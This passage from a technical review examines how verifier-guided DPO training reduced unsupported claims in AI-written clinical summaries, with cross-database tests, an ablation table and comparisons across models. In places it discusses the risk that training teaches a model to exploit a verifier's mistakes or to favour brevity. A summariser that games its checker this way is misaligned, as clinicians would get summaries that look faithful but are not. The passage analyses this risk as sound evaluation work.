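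Model selection could have added to this effect. Liu and colleagues used the same verifier to compare several values of β and training lengths on 48 prompts from eight development patients. With β at 0.05, the share of claims with warnings was 8.3% after one epoch, 2.8% after two and 1.6% after three, and they chose the three-epoch version. They required the model to maintain its output length and number of claims, but a model that had learned the verifier's mistakes could still pass these checks.

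GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the improvement is real. The number of warnings per summary fell by 1.62. If the trained model had removed claims with warnings whether or not the warnings were correct, unsupported claims would have fallen by only about 0.36 per summary. By GPT-4o's count, they fell by 0.88. Training may have averaged over many unreliable warnings and picked up what the correctly flagged claims had in common, such as stating trends or procedures that the notes did not mention.

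The two judges had different evidence, however. The verifier searched the patient's record and could use up to 50 passages per claim, while GPT-4o was given only the excerpts in the summariser's prompt. A claim supported elsewhere in the record could therefore pass the verifier's check and fail GPT-4o's. The relative fall was 82% by the verifier's judgements and 45% by GPT-4o's, but this gap could reflect the difference in evidence as well as the verifier's role in training. A cleaner comparison would give both judges the same passages.

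GPT-4o also labelled many claims "not addressed". If these count as unsupported, as they would under VeriScore's rule, the share of claims without support in the excerpts fell from about 35% to 26%, which is still a clear improvement.

In the blinded comparison described earlier, the two researchers made 100 assessments of faithfulness, of which 56 favoured the trained model, 18 favoured the untrained one and 26 were ties. These results do not come from the automatic judges, but both researchers assessed the same 50 pairs of summaries, so the 100 assessments are not independent. Neither researcher was a practising clinician, so although they could check whether a statement appeared in the evidence, they were less qualified to judge whether a mistake would matter for the patient's care.

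### A thousand patients from another database

Liu and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. The number of claims barely changed, but the share judged unsupported fell from 1.94% to 0.93% when the training verifier checked them and from 11.17% to 10.22% when GPT-4o did.

Training again removed at least half of the unsupported claims according to the verifier, but fewer than one in ten according to GPT-4o. Before training, GPT-4o found unsupported claims at about the same rate as in the first test, while the verifier found them at less than a fifth of its earlier rate, so the verifier must have behaved differently on the new data. An audit on the original patients is therefore weak evidence of the verifier's error rates here.

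The fall of about one percentage point under GPT-4o is a better guide for a hospital considering the method than the larger fall on the original 20 patients. Even the smaller fall may be optimistic elsewhere, because both databases come from one hospital and note-taking practices differ between institutions.

### What each part of the pair rule contributed

To find out which conditions mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained models with three random seeds. The table shows how each change affected the training pairs, as measured by the same verifier. The last column is the number of claims in the chosen summary minus the number in the rejected one.

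| Pair rule | Pairs | Warnings, chosen | Warnings, rejected | Gap | Difference in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 1,533 | 0.41 | 4.30 | 3.89 | +0.3 |
| Random pairs | 1,899 | 2.36 | 2.47 | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| No high-confidence warning required | 1,882 | 0.95 | 4.92 | 3.97 | +0.5 |
| No credit for length or coverage | 1,576 | 0.30 | 4.64 | 4.34 | −1.6 |

Random pairing is the most important control. Liu and colleagues concluded from these runs that the gains came from the verifier's choice of pairs, since training on the model's own summaries was not enough to produce them.

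Dropping the requirement for a high-confidence warning produced more pairs and a slightly larger gap between chosen and rejected summaries. But the chosen summaries had more than twice as many warnings, so DPO more often trained the model toward text with doubtful claims. The gap can be large even when the chosen summary is mediocre, if the rejected one is very poor.

Removing the credit for length and coverage produced the largest gap in warnings between the chosen and rejected summaries, but not the best model. The gap grew by 0.46 warnings, but since most warnings are wrong, this corresponds to only about 0.1 more unsupported claims in the rejected summary. The chosen summary also now had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected one, and most claims are supported. The pairs with the larger gap therefore strongly trained the model to be brief, while adding very little information about accuracy.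 Part of the gap was also automatic, because a summary with fewer claims gives the verifier fewer chances to issue a warning.

Choosing a pair rule by the size of the verifier's gap is therefore risky. The gap is easy to calculate before training, but selecting for a large one favors rules that pick out the verifier's mistakes or the shortest summaries. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average, so these runs can distinguish informative pairs from random ones but probably not two rules with similar results.

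### The missing comparison

All four sets of pairs came from the same verifier, so the ablation shows the effect of the pair rule, not of the error rates. Liu and colleagues also varied how strict the warnings were, and found that the number of pairs stayed between about 1,500 and 1,540 and the gap stayed between 3.9 and 4.4. They did not train new models on those pairs. Doing so would take little extra work, although each setting changes both error rates at once. Varying one rate alone would require gold labels for the policy's own candidate summaries, and the clinicians labelled only existing summaries.

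The main experiments also used a single base model. Seethakantha and colleagues provide some evidence on others, using a different verifier and a different way of building pairs. A program that matches medical concepts marked doubtful passages in a summary, the model revised them, and DPO then treated the revised version as chosen and the original as rejected. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each text counted the errors before and after training:

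| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15 | 13 |

Two clinicians annotated the first model's texts and resolved their disagreements, while only one annotated the other models' texts. The benefit varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. The verifier looks for concepts missing from the notes, so it could easily overlook a wrong statement about a concept that is present. Yet when the researchers used it to guide revisions without training, contradictions fell to 1, so the revised texts probably contained corrections that the model did not learn. The counts are too small to establish the cause, and this study did not vary the verifier's accuracy either.
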